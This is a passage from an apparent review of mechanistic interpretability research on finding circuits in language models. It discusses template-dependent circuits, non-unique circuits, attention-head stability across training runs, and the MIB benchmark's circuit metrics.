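Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates use different circuits, although paraphrasing appears to have little effect in the table. In GPT-2 small, they searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement sentences. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, a patch based on another sentence's circuit should have encouraged plural verbs but made the model favour singular ones. Templates also mattered on the name and later-year tasks and in Pythia-160M.

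The two results can both hold. Méloux and colleagues looked for one circuit per dataset, and a circuit averaged over a mixture of templates can stay much the same even if no single sentence uses all of it. Wu and colleagues looked at individual sentences. They saw the sharpest split on the verb-agreement task, which Méloux and colleagues left out of the paraphrase test.

More data will not remove this kind of variation, because it comes from the model itself. A role such as "makes the verb agree" may hold only for some sentence structures, but that doesn't mean the heads' functions change. When Nainani and colleagues repeated both names in the name task, they found the same 26 heads but had to add connections between them. Comparing only the connections would have made the circuit look partly different.

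### More than one circuit can fit

Even a stable search can return just one of several equally good answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough that they could check every candidate. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. When they ran each possible subnetwork alone, 85 gave the right output every time. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these as logic gates.

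They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as its intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches for just two candidate algorithms, with some for each. Fewer than 2 per cent of the many small networks they tested had exactly one match, and larger networks had far more matches. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of matches, at least up to four gates.

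These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The 85 circuits did not have to be minimal, so some may differ only in harmless extra connections, and XOR has only four possible inputs before noise. Having to handle all of English constrains a model's circuits much more. However, researchers also judge circuits in real models by whether they reproduce the behaviour, and that test did not single out one circuit even for XOR. A circuit that passes shows one way the network could produce the behaviour, but showing that the intact network produces it that way takes interventions on the whole network.

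Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, report a different kind of non-uniqueness in Mamba-2. This language model has no attention and instead carries a compressed state forward through the text, with a gate that sets how strongly each token overwrites that state. The gate responds unusually strongly to line breaks and to the marker that opens a text. Each gate is shared by a group of channels called a "head", which has little in common with an attention head.

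Jiang and Zhang selected the heads whose gates responded specifically to the opening marker. Ablating them raised the model's loss on the first eight tokens of a text much more than ablating random heads did. Ablating a second set, the heads with the highest activity, raised this loss at least as much, although it shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first.

Mamba-2 needs both sets of heads, since ablating one would do little harm if the other could do the job alone, as each of the 85 circuits in the XOR network can. Selecting heads by their response to the marker therefore finds only part of what the model depends on. Changing the input to the gates, whose signal was used to select the heads, moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. These results support the claim that the heads matter at the start of a text, but not that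 they matter because of how their gates respond to the marker. In the older Mamba-1, which has a separate gate for every channel, the same selection picked out the important units more reliably.

### Training the network again

Since head numbers don't correspond between training runs of the same architecture, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for each head's closest counterpart in the same layer of every other network. For head $h$ in layer $l$ of run $m$, the stability is

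$$S(h) = \text{mean}_{n \neq m} \; \max_{h' \in \text{layer } l \text{ of run } n} \; \text{mean}_p \; \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A_{h'}(p)\big)$$

where $A_h(p)$ holds the head's attention weights on prompt $p$. A score of 1 means that every other run has a head that attends in the same way. Bali and colleagues studied 26 configurations and trained each one 50 times, except for those the size of GPT-2 small, which they trained five times.

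Heads were most stable in the first and last layers and least stable in the middle. In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, and the best match for a middle-layer head was more often in a neighbouring layer. Deeper models and longer prompts gave lower scores. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made heads considerably more stable. The residual stream varied much less between runs than the heads did. In deeper layers, the unstable heads mattered more to the model than the other heads in their layer, so some of the heads researchers would most like to label are among the least likely to recur.

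The score compares where heads read but not what they write, so two matched heads could still have opposite effects on the output, as name movers and negative name movers do. It can also miss a role that survives retraining if one run has a single head for a job and another divides the job between two, because neither of the two may closely resemble the original. All five of He and colleagues' retrained models solved the name task with two or three heads, which shows that a recurring function can be found without matching attention patterns. A missing counterpart undermines claims about an architecture, such as that models of this size have a head for some job in layer 5, but not the finding that a head has a role in its own network.

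Researchers can also look for a component's role by following a model through training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how Pythia models separate the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". It measured how well the distance between a model's two representations of the word predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings are. Performance jumped at around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. At about the same time, two heads in layer 3 of the 14-million-parameter model began to attend to the word that settles the meaning.

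The heads appear as disambiguation performance jumps, but this is weak evidence of their role, since induction heads also appear in Pythia models around step 1,000. Rivière and Trott therefore changed the sentences, for example by inserting "kind of" before the ambiguous noun or letting a verb settle its meaning. The heads in the small model coped poorly with these changes, so "disambiguation head" is too broad a label for them. Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model generalised much better. Ablating the candidate heads reduced performance, most clearly in the small model, which can barely disambiguate to begin with. It explained only 15 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 52 per cent for the larger model.

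### A benchmark for finding circuits

With so many choices open, a new search method can look good simply because its inventors chose a favourable test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed the tasks, models and corrupted prompts in advance and kept part of the test data private. The circuit part covers the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scores each method on circuits of many sizes. If $f_k$ is the share of the model's performance that a circuit keeps when it contains a proportion $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

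$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f_k \, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f_k| \, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform better on the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave more like the model, and 0 is a perfect match. If a method's circuits matched the model's performance at half the circuit sizes and tripled it at the other half, CPR would be 2 and CMD would be 1.

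Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to follow a known circuit. For that model, they report how well a method ranks the circuit's connections above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Method | CMD, names, GPT-2 small | CMD, names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
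| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| The same, with mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| The same, with optimal ablation | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching, which the faster methods are meant to approximate, did badly on Qwen and worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it needs so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and that it shares the weakness of every method that scores connections one at a time. Searches that used mean or optimal ablation did worse on GPT-2 small, as expected, because the benchmark's test uses corrupted prompts. They did slightly better on the known circuit, so scores on the benchmark's test are an imperfect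 guide to whether a method finds the right connections.

Later entries improved the scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR. Dropping connections whose effect changed sign between resampled datasets helped to give strong CMD. This method makes practical use of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, it did worse than integrated gradients over inputs, scoring 0.45 against 0.14 (lower is better). Arora and colleagues had the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

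The averaging method reached a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small, so its circuits preferred the right name far more strongly than the full model does. A circuit can do that by leaving out components that weaken this preference, such as the negative name movers. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object that this overshoot raises a circuit's CPR. They add two measures that bear more directly on roles. The first, which corresponds to necessity, is how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit's components take their corrupted values. The second, which corresponds to selectivity, subtracts from this the average damage that the same change does to other tasks.

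Their search method scores whole sets of heads and sometimes holds later heads at their original values so that they cannot compensate. With the usual one-at-a-time scores, the backup name movers of GPT-2 small scored higher than the name movers, 0.74 to 0.14. When they averaged over sets of heads and over which heads were held fixed, the name movers scored higher, 1.16 to 0.60, which matches the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned. An untuned run of the search also did better on the benchmark's CMD metric than the published circuits of a strong recent method.

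None of these scores measures whether a method found the true circuit of an ordinary language model, because that circuit is unknown. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method finds a circuit that is unique or provably correct. The paper instead uses transformers trained to carry out programs written in advance, but only 8 of the 30 models it tried reproduced their programs closely enough to use.
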